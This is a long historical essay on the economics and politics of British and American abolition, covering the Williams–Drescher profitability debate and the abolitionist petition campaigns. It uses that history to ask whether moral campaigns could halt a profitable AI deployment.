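# Can moral mobilization halt profitable AI deployment? The evidence from the abolition of slavery

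## What did Britain and the United States abolish, and why does it matter for AI?

Between 1780 and 1865 Britain and the United States outlawed both the trade that carried captives from Africa to the Americas and slavery itself. Organised campaigners demanded abolition on moral grounds, and slaveholders, merchants and their allies in Parliament and Congress fought it for decades. Since 1944 historians have argued over whether slavery was still profitable when governments ended it. The answer bears on whether public conviction could stop companies from deploying artificial intelligence (AI) while they profit from it.

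The law treated the slave trade separately from emancipation. The slave trade was the buying of captives in Africa and their shipment to the Americas, and emancipation was the legal freeing of people already enslaved. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 but allowed slavery in its colonies for another quarter of a century. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) uses "abolition" only for the ban on the trade, while other writers use it for both the ban and emancipation.

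### How the Atlantic slave economy worked

The supply of captives came largely from wars in West Africa. In the eighteenth century, the expanding centralised states of Oyo, Dahomey and Asante fought one another and their weaker neighbours, and European traders bought the prisoners with guns, cloth and other goods. *Slavery and the British Economy* (Daunton, 2023) cites an estimate that 180,000 guns a year were reaching the Gold and Slave Coasts by 1730. The guns led to more war, which produced more captives. According to estimates from SlaveVoyages, a database of some 36,000 Atlantic crossings, ships took on about 12.5 million people in Africa and landed 10.7 million. Most of the other 1.8 million died at sea. Britain's part in the trade peaked between 1751 and 1775, when British ships carried 832,047 captives, 43 per cent of everyone shipped in those years. Jamaica alone took 272,038.

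Work on Jamaican sugar estates was so harsh, and disease so common, that more enslaved people died than were born. The Mesopotamia estate bought 160 people between 1762 and 1789, but its enslaved population grew by only 31. Caribbean planters therefore depended on a steady supply of new captives. In North America the enslaved population grew through births, so a ban on imports threatened American planters far less than Jamaican ones.

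The islands depended on long-distance trade. Planters found it cheaper to use their land for sugar cane and buy maize from the North American colonies, which spent the proceeds on British manufactures. The sugar went to Britain, where duties on foreign sugar protected its price. British mills also used plantation cotton, first from the West Indies and Brazil and later from the southern United States.

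The slave trade and the plantations it supplied ran on credit. Many months passed between fitting out a slave ship and selling the sugar its captives grew, and planters borrowed heavily to buy land and people. Underwriters insured the ships and their cargoes, and the historian Joseph Inikori estimates that the slave and West India trades accounted for more than 60 per cent of British marine insurance.

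The most visible fortunes went to planters such as William Beckford, who owned estates in Jamaica and became Lord Mayor of London. Shipbuilders, sugar refiners and insurers profited less directly, as did the African rulers and dealers who sold captives. Thomas Heywood, a Liverpool merchant in the Atlantic trades, became a banker and financed Lancashire industry. British consumers and taxpayers bore part of the cost through higher sugar prices and spending on garrisons and warships, which opponents of slavery emphasized. Historians call the planters, merchants and members of Parliament who defended the system the West India interest.

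### A short chronology

In 1787 Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded the Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade. They attacked the trade first because they believed that ending it was the first step towards ending slavery altogether, according to UK Parliament's *1807 Abolition of the Slave Trade*. They published the testimony of former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, boycotted slave-grown goods and petitioned Parliament. Their campaign was an example of moral mobilization, which here means organised public action on grounds of right and wrong, through petitions, boycotts, votes, protest or refusal to work.

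For nearly twenty years the campaign failed to win a ban. An abolition bill fell in 1805, which UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* counts as the eleventh failure in fifteen years. In May 1806 Parliament forbade British traders to supply enslaved people to foreign territories. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* estimates that this Act alone destroyed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the British slave trade. A further Act in July, listed in *Acts of Parliament on slavery and the slave trade*, barred ships new to the trade from joining it for two years.

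Britain's general ban on the slave trade came in 1807. The Lords approved it in principle by 100 votes to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16, and it became law on 25 March. The Act, whose text is in *Legislation on the slave trade*, set a fine of £100 for every person bought or sold after 1 May. It also made offenders forfeit their ships and outlawed insurance on slaving voyages.

Slavery itself continued in the colonies. Enslaved people rebelled in Demerara in 1823 and in Jamaica in 1831, the campaign in Britain revived, and in August 1833 Parliament passed the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*. From 1 August 1834, the Act freed children under six and made everyone older an "apprenticed labourer". The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* describes how apprentices remained tied to the estates and worked without pay. The Act also granted owners public money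 as compensation for the loss of their legal property, but gave the enslaved nothing. Campaigners soon reported that violence against the apprentices had increased, and the government abandoned the scheme two years early, as the University of Aberdeen's *Ending slavery* recounts. The apprentices became fully free at midnight on 31 July 1838.

In the United States, the northern states abolished slavery first. Pennsylvania's 1780 law freed nobody when it passed, and children born to enslaved mothers after that date had to serve the mother's owner until they were 28. Connecticut and Rhode Island adopted gradual laws in 1784, New York in 1799 and New Jersey in 1804, while in Massachusetts three court cases between 1781 and 1783 set a precedent for immediate emancipation. Owners found ways around the gradual laws. Mount Vernon's *Gradual Abolition Act of 1780* describes how George Washington,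 while president in Philadelphia, had his enslaved servants moved out of Pennsylvania every six months so that they could not claim freedom there. The laws also took decades to end slavery. New York set its end for 4 July 1827, and Historic Hudson Valley's *Gradual Emancipation Acts* notes that New Jersey's census still listed 18 enslaved people in 1860.

The U.S. Constitution barred Congress from stopping the import of captives before 1808. The *Act Prohibiting Importation of Slaves*, which Congress passed in March 1807, closed American ports to the trade from 1 January 1808, the earliest date allowed. Buying and selling people inside the country remained legal, and that domestic trade became more important.

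Emancipation came out of the Civil War, which began in 1861 after southern states had left the Union. President Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 covered only the areas in rebellion, not the loyal border states. Ending slavery nationwide required the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution. According to the US National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*, the House of Representatives failed to pass the amendment in 1864, then approved it in January 1865 by 119 votes to 56. Enough states had ratified it by 6 December 1865.

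### Four meanings of "profitable"

Whether slavery was still profitable at these dates depends partly on the word, which covers four different claims:

- Owners earned a good rate of return, that is, a high yearly profit as a percentage of the money invested.
- Asset values were rising. An asset value is what an owner could sell a property for today, and it depends on the profit that buyers expect later.
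- The business made up a large part of the national economy.
- Its prospects were good, so that without a ban it would have gone on paying.

Suppose a sugar estate cost its owner £10,000 and earns £1,000 a year, a return of 10 per cent when safe loans pay 5 per cent. If buyers expect the £1,000 to continue for ever, they will pay up to £20,000 for the estate, because £20,000 lent at 5 per cent brings in the same income. If they come to believe that the soil will give out in five years, the price falls to about £4,300, which is what five annual payments of £1,000 are worth today. The owner still earns £1,000 this year, and the return on the original outlay is still 10 per cent. If the buyers are wrong about the soil, the asset value is low even though the prospects are good. In a country that produces £100 million a year, the estate is a tiny part of the economy in all of these cases.

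Politics can lower an estate's price just as the soil can. If buyers expect Parliament to close the estate in five years without compensation, they will again pay only £4,300, even if the business is sound. A fall in the price of plantations or of enslaved people may therefore reflect fear of abolition rather than commercial decline. Hopes of compensation would raise the price.

Estimates of the size of the business also depend on what is counted. Eltis and Engerman put the value that Caribbean sugar plantations added in 1805 at about 2 per cent of British output. Klas Rönnbäck's wider total, which also includes the slave trade and the British industries that depended on the plantations, peaks at about 10 per cent of GDP, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Income from slavery affects today's economy in the UK*. Heblich, Redding and Voth estimate in *Slavery and the British Industrial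 Revolution* that wealth from slavery raised British income by as much as a decade of ordinary growth would have. None of these figures shows whether a planter in 1807 was earning a good return, or could expect to be earning one in 1830. Daunton holds that Caribbean profits were high from the 1780s to 1807, while the planters were losing the influence in London that protected them.

### What the dispute means for AI

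Eric Williams argued in 1944 that British slavery fell because it had lost its economic value, and Seymour Drescher answered in 1977 that Britain had destroyed a business that was still valuable and growing. Historians still disagree, and Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, listed recent books by Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden as dissents from his view. If Williams was right, abolition ended a declining business and provides little evidence about stopping a profitable one. If Drescher was right, a government gave up a large income because enough of its citizens thought it was wrong, and people who want to restrain AI have a precedent.

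Campaigners already treat abolition as a precedent. Anthis and Anthis wrote their study for the movement against animal farming, and they advise activists to lead with moral arguments and use economic ones only as support. That is good advice if moral argument brought about the abolitions of 1807 and 1833, but if falling profits did, the same tactics could fail against a profitable industry.

As with sugar, some of the four claims can be true of AI while others are false. A company that loses money every year has a poor rate of return, but its asset value can be high because investors expect profits later. A campaign against such a company threatens those expected profits more than its current earnings, and the investors who bought in at the high price would have the most to lose.

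Deploying an AI system means putting it into use by customers, workers or the state, as distinct from developing it. Halting deployment could mean that a government bans it outright, delays it until a fixed date or until developers meet some condition, or limits particular uses and allows the rest. A company could also do any of these itself under public pressure.

The history of abolition includes something like a limit, a delay and a ban, as well as emancipation. The Act of May 1806 was a limit, since it barred British traders from selling to certain customers but let them keep supplying Britain's own long-held colonies. It passed in wartime and offered British planters the prospect of weaker foreign competitors, so it is poor evidence that conviction can beat profit. The July Act comes closest to a delay, because it held the trade at its existing size for two years. The ban of 1807 is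 stronger evidence that conviction can beat profit, though it too spared the larger interest, since planters kept the people they already held. Only emancipation took the owners' property. Britain reached it 46 years after the committee of 1787 first met, and paid the owners, while the United States reached it through a war. Delay more often helped owners than hurt them, as when Pennsylvania gave them 28 years of a child's labour before freedom. The same could happen with AI if a law with a distant starting date left companies free to expand until then.

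## Was British slavery losing money when Parliament acted?

Parliament acted against slavery in 1807 and again in 1833, and the plantations changed considerably between those dates. Historians who think slavery was failing have usually thought it was failing at both dates. Two books, published sixteen years apart, developed this argument, known as the decline thesis.

### The decline thesis, from Ragatz to Williams

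The American historian Lowell Ragatz published the first detailed account of the planters' troubles, *The Fall of the Planter Class in the British Caribbean*, in 1928. He wrote mainly about Jamaica, Barbados and the Leeward Islands, where planters had grown sugar since the seventeenth century. The first planters had fresh soil, and the Navigation Acts, which reserved colonial trade for British subjects, guaranteed them a high price in Britain. Later generations farmed wastefully and kept relying on the protected price. Ragatz concluded that even without abolition the planters "must still inevitably have suffered the general ruin" (quoted in Petley 2012, *Rethinking the fall of the planter class*).

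Ragatz dated the first blow to 1763, when Britain acquired Grenada, Dominica, St Vincent and Tobago at the end of the Seven Years' War. Established planters had lobbied against acquiring more sugar islands, which would compete with theirs in the protected market. They kept Guadeloupe and Martinique French but could not stop the other acquisitions. British West Indian sugar output more than doubled between 1750 and 1775 (Ryden 2001, *Does Decline Make Sense?*). Grenada alone was soon sending England about 12,000 hogsheads (some 9,000 tons) a year.

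Eric Williams, a Trinidadian historian and later prime minister, argued that this decline caused abolition. *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) starts with the American Revolution, when war cut the islands off from the North American farms that fed them and the prices of flour, maize and salted meat doubled. In Jamaica 15,000 enslaved people died of famine between 1780 and 1787. Planters stopped expanding, and slave traders sailed from island to island with little hope of selling their captives. Williams held that American independence marked the start of the islands' "uninterrupted decline".

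Williams next argued that the protected price encouraged planters to grow more sugar than the British market could absorb, and that their costs were too high for them to sell the surplus easily elsewhere. He summarized the argument this way: "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition; overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation."

Williams identified industrialists as the group in Britain with a reason to act. While manufacturers depended on West Indian trade, they ignored slavery or defended it. Once they could sell to the whole world, they wanted free trade, and the planters' monopoly of the British sugar market was an obstacle. According to Williams, they attacked slavery as a first step towards destroying the monopoly.

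These last two steps are hard to reconcile. Cutting off the supply of captives would, if anything, make sugar scarcer and more expensive, which might help a planter facing a glut but could only hurt a manufacturer who wanted cheap sugar for his workers. A Parliament of free traders could more simply have lowered the duty on foreign sugar, but Parliament did not equalise the sugar duties until 1846, thirteen years after it legislated for emancipation. The essay *Slavery and British Industrialisation* makes a similar objection, that free trade became a serious force in British politics only after 1834.

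### What Drescher measured

For a generation, even historians who rejected Williams's conclusion accepted that the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher challenged that premise in *Econocide* (1977), whose title was his word for economic suicide. He used trade statistics that were available to members of Parliament and the public at the time. Their availability matters because decline could have moved Parliament to act only if members could see it.

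Trade statistics suggest that British slavery was still growing when Parliament acted. The value of trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The British West Indies' share of all British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803 to 1807, as Parliament moved towards the ban. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) take this figure from Drescher and add that the West Indian trade was then worth more than all the rest of Britain's trade with its empire. British colonies grew a rising share of the world's sugar, 55 per cent in 1805 and 1806, and British ships carried a rising share of the captives who crossed the Atlantic, 52 per cent between 1791 and 1805.

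Drescher also looked at whether British slavery had room to grow. During the wars with France, Britain captured Trinidad and Demerara, the district of Guiana where Dutch planters had begun to clear a fertile coast. Both had large tracts of good unplanted land, as did parts of Jamaica. Around 1804 and 1805, according to *Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, the British West Indies took in about 24,900 enslaved people a year, compared with 23,300 for Brazil, 17,900 for the United States and 12,500 for Spanish America. Some 17,000 of the British total went to Demerara, Trinidad and Jamaica, which suggests that planters there expected to stay in business.

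David Eltis added evidence about demand in *Economic Growth and the Ending of the Transatlantic Slave Trade* (1987). Between 1785 and 1805, British sugar consumption rose by 80 per cent and cotton imports quadrupled, even though the real prices of both rose. Demand was therefore growing for two crops that slaves could produce cheaply. Eltis concluded that economic self-interest and antislavery policy were profoundly at odds, for Britain as well as for the Americas. He estimated that if Britain had not banned the slave trade, British ships would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830.

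Trade shares are good evidence of a business's size and growth, but weaker evidence of its profit. Two events outside the planters' control also raised these shares. The revolution that began in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) in 1791 removed a major French competitor, which by itself increased Britain's share of world sugar. War with France disrupted trade with continental Europe, and any loss there increased the West Indian share of British trade even if West Indian trade did not grow. Drescher's figures therefore somewhat exaggerate the planters' own success, but they are still very hard to reconcile with an unbroken decline from 1783.

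### What planters earned

Historians rely on J. R. Ward's *The Profitability of Sugar Planting in the British West Indies, 1650-1834* (1978) for estimates of what planters earned on their capital in successive periods. Returns averaged 13.5 per cent a year during the Seven Years' War, the highest of any period, and about 9 per cent between the peace of 1763 and the American Revolution. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* compares these returns with those on government bonds (3 to 3.5 per cent), agricultural land (4 to 6 per cent) and slaving voyages (less than 10 per cent).

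Ward's figures count against Ragatz's dating of the decline. In the dozen years after 1763, when competition from new islands was supposedly ruining the old ones, sugar planting still earned roughly twice the return on land in Britain. Trevor Burnard's work on Jamaica also supports this picture, arguing that the great Jamaican fortunes rested on sound management and good returns on borrowed money, and that by the American Revolution the island was worth as much to Britain commercially as a large English county.

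After the setback of the American war, profits were high again in the 1790s. According to the essay, planters usually made good money from about 1790 until the ban, except for a short period of difficulty around 1805 to 1807. This exception matters because the argument depends most on profits being high just before the ban. Drescher's side and his most careful critics now disagree mainly about whether the difficulty was temporary or the start of a collapse.

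### The sugar glut

The critic, David Beck Ryden, objected that Ragatz, Williams and Drescher had all used London sugar prices, which are a poor guide to what planters received. In wartime, merchant ships carried extra cannon and larger crews, waited for convoys and cost more to insure, and the London price had to cover these costs. Ryden found that the gap between the London and Jamaican prices widened by 4 shillings and 8 pence per hundredweight during war. A planter could therefore be 8 pence per hundredweight worse off even when the London price rose by 4 shillings.

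General inflation also distorted the series. The government borrowed heavily from the Bank of England to pay for the war, and the Bank stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1797. One West Indian agent complained that British goods cost twice what they had twenty years before, so a planter who sold sugar at an unchanged price was growing poorer.

Ryden built a better price series from Jamaican records. When a plantation's owner was an absentee, a woman, a child or an invalid, Jamaican law required the manager to swear to the year's crop before a magistrate, to prevent fraud. Some of these "crop accounts" record the prices merchants paid for sugar in Jamaica. Ryden collected these prices for 1753 to 1807, mostly from the western parish of Westmoreland, and adjusted them for inflation. Prices trended downward over the period. They rose briefly after the revolution in Saint-Domingue, then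 fell by 10.5 shillings per hundredweight, or more than 40 per cent, between 1795 and 1807. The real price planters received must therefore have fallen from at most about 26 shillings to less than 16.

Ryden grants that a long fall in price does not by itself show decline, since efficient producers can cut prices and still prosper. Jamaican estates had adopted the plough and new irrigation methods. But he thinks prices fell too steeply after 1795 for costs to have kept pace. A new variety of cane did not raise output as much as planters had hoped, and few estates had steam engines.

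Suppose an estate sells 1,000 hundredweight of sugar at 25 shillings and spends £800 on running costs. It earns £1,250 and makes a profit of £450. At 15 shillings, the same crop earns £750 and the estate loses £50. The owner's natural response is to ship more sugar, but if every owner does so, the glut gets worse. Exports can therefore reach a record while profits disappear. A chapter in Ryden's later book is titled "A business paradox: rising productivity and collapsing profitability".

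The tariff on foreign sugar stopped protecting the planters once the colonies sent more sugar than the home market could absorb. The surplus had to be sold on the Continent, where it competed with sugar from other countries, and the price there then set the price at home too. Ryden dates this change to the late 1790s, when British growers first met foreign competition that the Navigation Acts could not keep out. At least four substantial pamphlets on the crisis in the sugar economy appeared in 1807 alone.

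From this evidence Ryden, in *West Indian slavery and British abolition, 1783-1807* (2009), argued that a faltering sugar economy after 1799 tipped the scales in favour of the abolitionists. He also reconstructed who attended meetings of the planters' London lobby and how its members' fortunes were faring. His claim is narrower than Williams's, since he argues that a weak sugar economy made abolition easier to pass, not that economic interest demanded it. A review in sehepunkte (2009), a German journal of history reviews, found the analysis compelling on those terms. Petley also accepts that planters faced a financial crisis by the time Parliament acted, especially in older colonies such as Jamaica.

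Ryden's price series has limits. Most sugar left Jamaica on consignment, with the planter paying the freight and an agent selling it in Britain, so local sales were a minority of the trade. Most of the recorded local sales also come from a single parish. In addition, 1795 is a poor year to start measuring from, because the loss of Saint-Domingue's crop had made sugar unusually expensive. A price that falls from a wartime peak may only be returning to normal, though the long downward trend suggests that the normal price was itself falling.

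Selwyn Carrington's *The Sugar Industry and the Abolition of the Slave Trade, 1775–1810* (2002) defends the older view that the plantations never properly recovered from the American Revolution. That view is hard to reconcile with the boom of the 1790s, when the sector earned high profits and set trade records.

The other dissent comes from Joseph Inikori's *Africans and the Industrial Revolution in England* (2002), a book mainly about African labour's contribution to British industry. Inikori says in passing that Williams's case for the economic basis of abolition has survived its critics. But he also stresses that trade with the slave economies of the Atlantic was the most dynamic part of English overseas commerce until 1850, which Drescher cites as a problem for the decline thesis. The problem is smaller than it seems, because most of the cotton used in British mills came from the United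 States, and British merchants sold heavily in Brazil. Slavery as a whole could be booming while Britain's own sugar islands mattered less to British industry each year. If so, Williams was wrong that slavery had stopped being profitable, but could still be right that manufacturers no longer needed sugar islands such as Jamaica.

### How Drescher's side answers

Drescher's main reply to the critics is that abolition caused the decline of the sugar industry, not the reverse. He also holds that members of Parliament gave little or no weight to economics when they voted. As for the crisis Ryden describes, Drescher's defenders can point out that a few bad years are normal in an expanding trade, because growers who have planted too much suffer until demand catches up. Eltis's consumption figures suggest that demand was catching up fast.

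Planters' opposition to a ban on the slave trade suggests that they still expected to make money from new supplies of labour. If too much sugar was the problem, established owners in Jamaica had a motive to welcome a ban, since they already held a workforce and their rivals in Trinidad and Demerara did not. William Wilberforce, the abolitionists' leader in the Commons, saw no sign that they welcomed it. Shortly before the ban passed, according to *Fragmentation of Atlantic Slavery and British Intercolonial Slave Trade*, he told his constituents that most established planters sincerely believed it would cut their profits. He did not expect their opposition to end while uncultivated land remained in the western hemisphere. Jamaican owners also had a simpler reason to oppose a ban. Deaths exceeded births on their estates, so a ban would shrink their own workforce as well as their rivals'.

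David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, agreed in The New York Review of Books that Drescher's *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of Williams's argument. But he thought Drescher should have separated profitability more clearly from the "structural defects and social impoverishment" of the colonies. Contemporaries wrote constantly about exhausted soil, debt, bankruptcy and a dwindling white population, and Davis complained that nobody on Drescher's side had explained why so many of them believed the colonies were in decline. He suggested that they may have generalised from the small, old colonies of Barbados and the Leeward Islands and overlooked the frontier.

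Davis's distinction fits the evidence better than either extreme position. An estate can return 9 per cent a year and still depend on imported food, a tariff, borrowed money and a steady supply of captives to replace the dead. The owner does well while all four last, but the business is fragile because it fails if any one of them is lost. Ragatz mistook this fragility for ruin that had already begun. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade that supplied the captives.

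### The verdict for 1807

The business was large in 1807. It had a record share of British overseas trade, and Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the West Indian sugar crop of 1805 and 1806 was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income. Lower estimates count only the value that the plantations added. The business's prospects were also good, at least on the frontier, where planters with land in Trinidad or Demerara needed only more labourers. Jamaica's prospects were doubtful because its growers would have had to compete with the frontier.

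Returns are less certain. They had been good for most of the previous half-century, except during the American war, but were poor in the last few years before the ban. Ryden's Jamaican prices are the best evidence for those last years, and they make it likely that many owners in the older islands were earning little or nothing by 1807.

Asset values are the most ambiguous evidence. Ryden also estimated slave prices from the Jamaican archives, and he reads them, like his sugar prices, as a sign of financial trouble. Across the plantation Americas, however, slave prices kept rising through the first six decades of the nineteenth century, while prices on the African coast stayed low and fairly stable. Owners would not have kept paying more for labour unless they expected it to earn back its cost. By 1807, buyers in Jamaica had also been watching abolition bills come before Parliament for years.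 The prospect of a ban could raise prices, because it would make the enslaved people already on the island scarcer, or lower them, because an attack on slavery itself might follow.

The ban therefore came during a bad spell for a business that was still large and could have kept expanding on its newer land for decades. Drescher is right about its size and future, and Ryden is probably right about the poor state of many owners' finances. Williams's claim of unbroken decline since 1783 is wrong. The bad spell may have lost the planters votes, as Ryden argues, but it did not make the ban cheap, because most of what Britain gave up would have come in later years.

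### Emancipation: the same test, 1823 to 1833

In 1823 the abolitionists made the gradual ending of slavery their main aim, and in 1833 Parliament passed the Act that achieved it. By then the planters had gone a quarter of a century without new captives.

According to Davis, the enslaved population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the new sugar colonies between 1807 and 1834. That is a loss of about 0.4 per cent a year in Jamaica and 1.1 per cent a year on the frontier, where planters had the best land and needed workers most. The government made the shortage worse by restricting the sale and movement of enslaved people from the crowded old islands to the frontier, which could not grow without more labour. American planters faced no such limit and moved some 900,000 people from the eastern seaboard to the new cotton lands of the south-west in fifty years.

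Output and market share did fall, but the commonly quoted figures include years after emancipation. Kaufmann and Pape report that British West Indian sugar production dropped by nearly 25 per cent in the thirty-five years after the ban, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. That period ends in 1842, four years after the last apprentices went free, so the drop includes the disruption of emancipation and doesn't show how the plantations were doing when Parliament voted for it. Davis notes that the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until 1834.

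Britain lost market share mostly because its competitors grew, above all Cuba and Brazil, which went on importing enslaved Africans. Britain produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805. If its rivals produced the rest, the 25 per cent fall in British output and the 210 per cent rise in theirs would have cut its share to about 23 per cent. Had British output held steady, its share would still have dropped to about 28 per cent. By 1850 Britain's actual share was 15 per cent.

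The 1807 Act caused much of the British stagnation, because most of these colonies could maintain their enslaved populations only by importing Africans. Eltis estimates that 250,000 more Africans would have arrived without the Act. That is almost a third of the nearly 800,000 people Parliament freed in the 1830s, before allowing for deaths among the new arrivals. Britain could not have held 55 per cent of such a fast-growing market, but with that labour in Trinidad and Guiana it could have kept a much larger share.

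The Act explains less of Jamaica's trouble. Guiana's estates were more productive, and an open slave trade would have let them expand faster and take more of the market from the older islands. The sugar glut also continued after the ban. Petley reports that in the years after 1807 the planters' lobby asked ministers to let farmers feed sugar to British livestock, but that the government refused because it would have lost tax revenue. Parliament had not created Jamaica's problem with costs, and Ragatz was partly right on this point.

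The frontier colonies of Guiana and Trinidad were still making money in 1833. Nicholas Draper, whose research Petley summarises, describes a "new planter class" that owned estates there and earned better profits than owners in Jamaica, Barbados or Antigua. Most of these planters lived in Britain. Although their prospects were good, they were under pressure to give up slavery, and they took a leading part in negotiating the terms of emancipation, including the compensation, which favoured their colonies.

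The planters' search for labour after emancipation is further evidence that slavery was still profitable. Freed people would not accept the working conditions that had made sugar so profitable, and planters in Jamaica, Trinidad and Guiana turned to indentured workers from Africa and Asia. If free labour had been cheaper than slave labour, planters would not have needed to replace it. Davis points out that slavery also kept flourishing in Cuba, Brazil and the southern United States until governments there moved against it after 1860.

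In 1833 British slavery earned good returns in Guiana and Trinidad but poor ones on many estates in the older islands. Asset prices are weak evidence of returns in that year because emancipation had been publicly debated for ten years. The sector was still large but no longer central to British trade. Its prospects were much worse than in 1807, because its workforce was shrinking and the law forbade owners to replace it. Older islands with high costs had trouble selling their sugar at a profit, but the colonies that could grow it cheaply had too few people to grow as much as they could sell, so the phrase "overproduction in 1833" is misleading.

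## How did a moral campaign become law in 1807 and 1833?

Low sugar prices may have lost the planters some votes in 1807, but they cannot alone explain why Parliament closed a trade that still had decades of growth ahead of it. The rest of the explanation is political. Abolitionists needed majorities in both houses, and for most of the campaign few of their supporters could vote.

### A committee, a diagram and a boycott

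Quakers started the campaign. In 1783 they sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade and published a pamphlet warning that God would punish the nation for the trade. They also provided much of the money for the committee of 1787. But Quakers were Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England), and many Dissenters supported other reforms that alarmed conservatives. According to Kaufmann and Pape, Dissenters therefore did most of the organising and left the public leadership to Anglicans such as Thomas Clarkson and William Wilberforce.

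Clarkson later gave two reasons why the committee attacked only the slave trade. Planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat enslaved people better. Parliament also had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, whereas an attack on slavery itself would raise questions about property and the powers of the colonial legislatures, though the planters raised both questions against abolishing the trade as well.

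Most people in Britain knew slavery only through sugar, because the cruelty took place in Africa, at sea and in the Caribbean. In November 1788 Clarkson visited Plymouth and encouraged residents to form a committee. According to Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, the committee turned a description of the Liverpool slave ship Brookes from parliamentary hearings into a diagram of captives packed between the decks. Campaigners in London soon reproduced it, and it became the movement's best-known image. Because the details came from Parliament's own inquiry, the trade's defenders could not easily say they were invented.

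The committee turned this disgust into petitions through a routine that townspeople already knew. Residents signed a requisition asking the mayor to call a public meeting. The meeting agreed on a petition, which people then signed. Organizers planned these meetings carefully. In 1825 a Plymouth chemist, John Prideaux, advised abolitionists in the neighbouring town to meet privately first to draft the petition and decide what each person would do at the public meeting.

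Plymouth's organisers were established men. Sir William Elford, who chaired the first committee, was a banker and a government supporter. Lawyers supplied nearly a quarter of the signatures on the largest surviving requisition, from 1826. The people who signed the petitions were more varied. *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture* (2020) emphasises that every British subject had the right to petition. People without a vote could therefore still address the Commons. Historians know little about who signed, because officials cleared out old petitions and the fire of 1834 burned most of the rest.

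In 1791 and 1792 campaigners also asked households to give up West Indian sugar. Clarkson, himself a campaigner, estimated that 300,000 people did so. Any effect on the market did not last, since British sugar consumption grew rapidly in these decades. The boycott mattered more as a way of recruiting people. It let women, who could not vote, take part in the campaign. Some women also gave money, including a maidservant from a village near Plymouth who subscribed to the committee there. Anthis and Anthis conclude that a consumer campaign should focus on one symbol, as this one did with sugar, and link it clearly to a political demand.

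Kaufmann and Pape give these counts for four of the movement's petition drives:

| Year | Size | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 102 petitions, probably over 60,000 signatures | End the British slave trade | Parliament held inquiries |
| 1791–92 | 519 petitions, about 390,000 signatures | End the British slave trade | The Commons voted for gradual abolition, and the Lords shelved it |
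| 1814 | About 750,000 signatures | Stop France from resuming its slave trade | Ministers pressed for an international ban at the peace talks |
| 1833 | 5,020 petitions, nearly 1.5 million signatures | Free the enslaved in British colonies | Parliament passed the Emancipation Act |

The 1792 petitions carried signatures equal to almost 20 per cent of the country's adult men. The 1814 petitions drew more, but Huzzey considers that campaign abolitionism at its safest. Britain had already given up its own slave trade, and even Caribbean slaveholders could support a demand that France do the same. The size of a petition therefore partly reflects how little its signers would lose if the demand were met.

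Some signers did expect to lose money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield told Parliament that they would probably lose exports to Africa and wanted the slave trade abolished anyway. This is the clearest evidence that some petitioners put the cause above their own income, though it comes from a single town.

### Why the petitions of 1792 failed

The Commons rejected Wilberforce's first motion in April 1791 by 163 votes to 88. A year later, as the petitions arrived, he moved to end the trade immediately. Henry Dundas, the home secretary and a close ally of the prime minister, William Pitt, proposed adding the word "gradually". The House accepted the word by 193 to 125, and at about six in the morning it passed the amended motion by 230 to 85 (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*).

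Three weeks later Dundas presented a plan to end the trade on 1 January 1800. Until then, ships would be allowed to carry only young captives, and no more males than females, so that the enslaved population could eventually maintain its numbers through births. Merchants would receive compensation for their losses, and the colonial legislatures would have to agree. The Commons brought the date forward to 1796, and Dundas withdrew from the proceedings. Pitt removed the compensation and sent the measure to the Lords.

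In May the Lords decided, by 63 votes to 36, to hear evidence of their own. They heard witnesses for six days, stopped on 5 June and never voted on abolition. In February 1793 France declared war on Britain. Ministers had begun to suspect reformers of sympathizing with the French revolutionaries, and a campaign that could gather 390,000 signatures now looked dangerous to them. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* notes that popular support sometimes harmed a cause by scaring the government.

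Historians disagree about whether better tactics would have won. Beilby Porteus, the Bishop of London and an ally of Wilberforce, thought Wilberforce should have proposed gradual abolition himself to control its terms. James Walvin and Judith Jennings argue that a better parliamentary manager could have won over the moderates and passed abolition as early as 1793. At the time, people on both sides doubted that an immediate ban could pass. Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's agent in London, believed the planters would have won in the Commons if Dundas had not offered members a compromise. Wilberforce saw no chance of getting any bill through the Lords.

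The Lords were the greater obstacle. Petitioners could embarrass a member of the Commons, and some could vote against him, but they had no power over a hereditary peer. George III also privately supported the planters. The petitions won a vote in principle in the Commons but could not force the Lords to act on it.

Dundas also helped defeat an abolition bill in 1796, which lost its third reading in the Commons by 74 votes to 70. Twelve Scottish members voted against it, all of them allies of Dundas, who managed Scottish elections for the government. Ten or twelve members who had earlier supported abolition missed the vote because they were in the country or at the opera. The Lords might still have rejected the bill, but its defeat in the Commons ended the best chance of abolition that decade. British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans from 1793 until the trade ended.

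### The West India interest's defence

The planters' lobby had money and connections. Mullen cites a count of 55 to 64 members of the Commons with West Indian ties in the Parliament elected in 1790, about twice the number of committed abolitionists. Kaufmann and Pape put the lobby's hard core at only 20 to 36 members. On either count the lobby was far short of a majority and had to persuade members with no stake in sugar. In 1792 and 1793 it spent more than £2,000 defending the slave trade, twice what the abolitionists spent attacking it.

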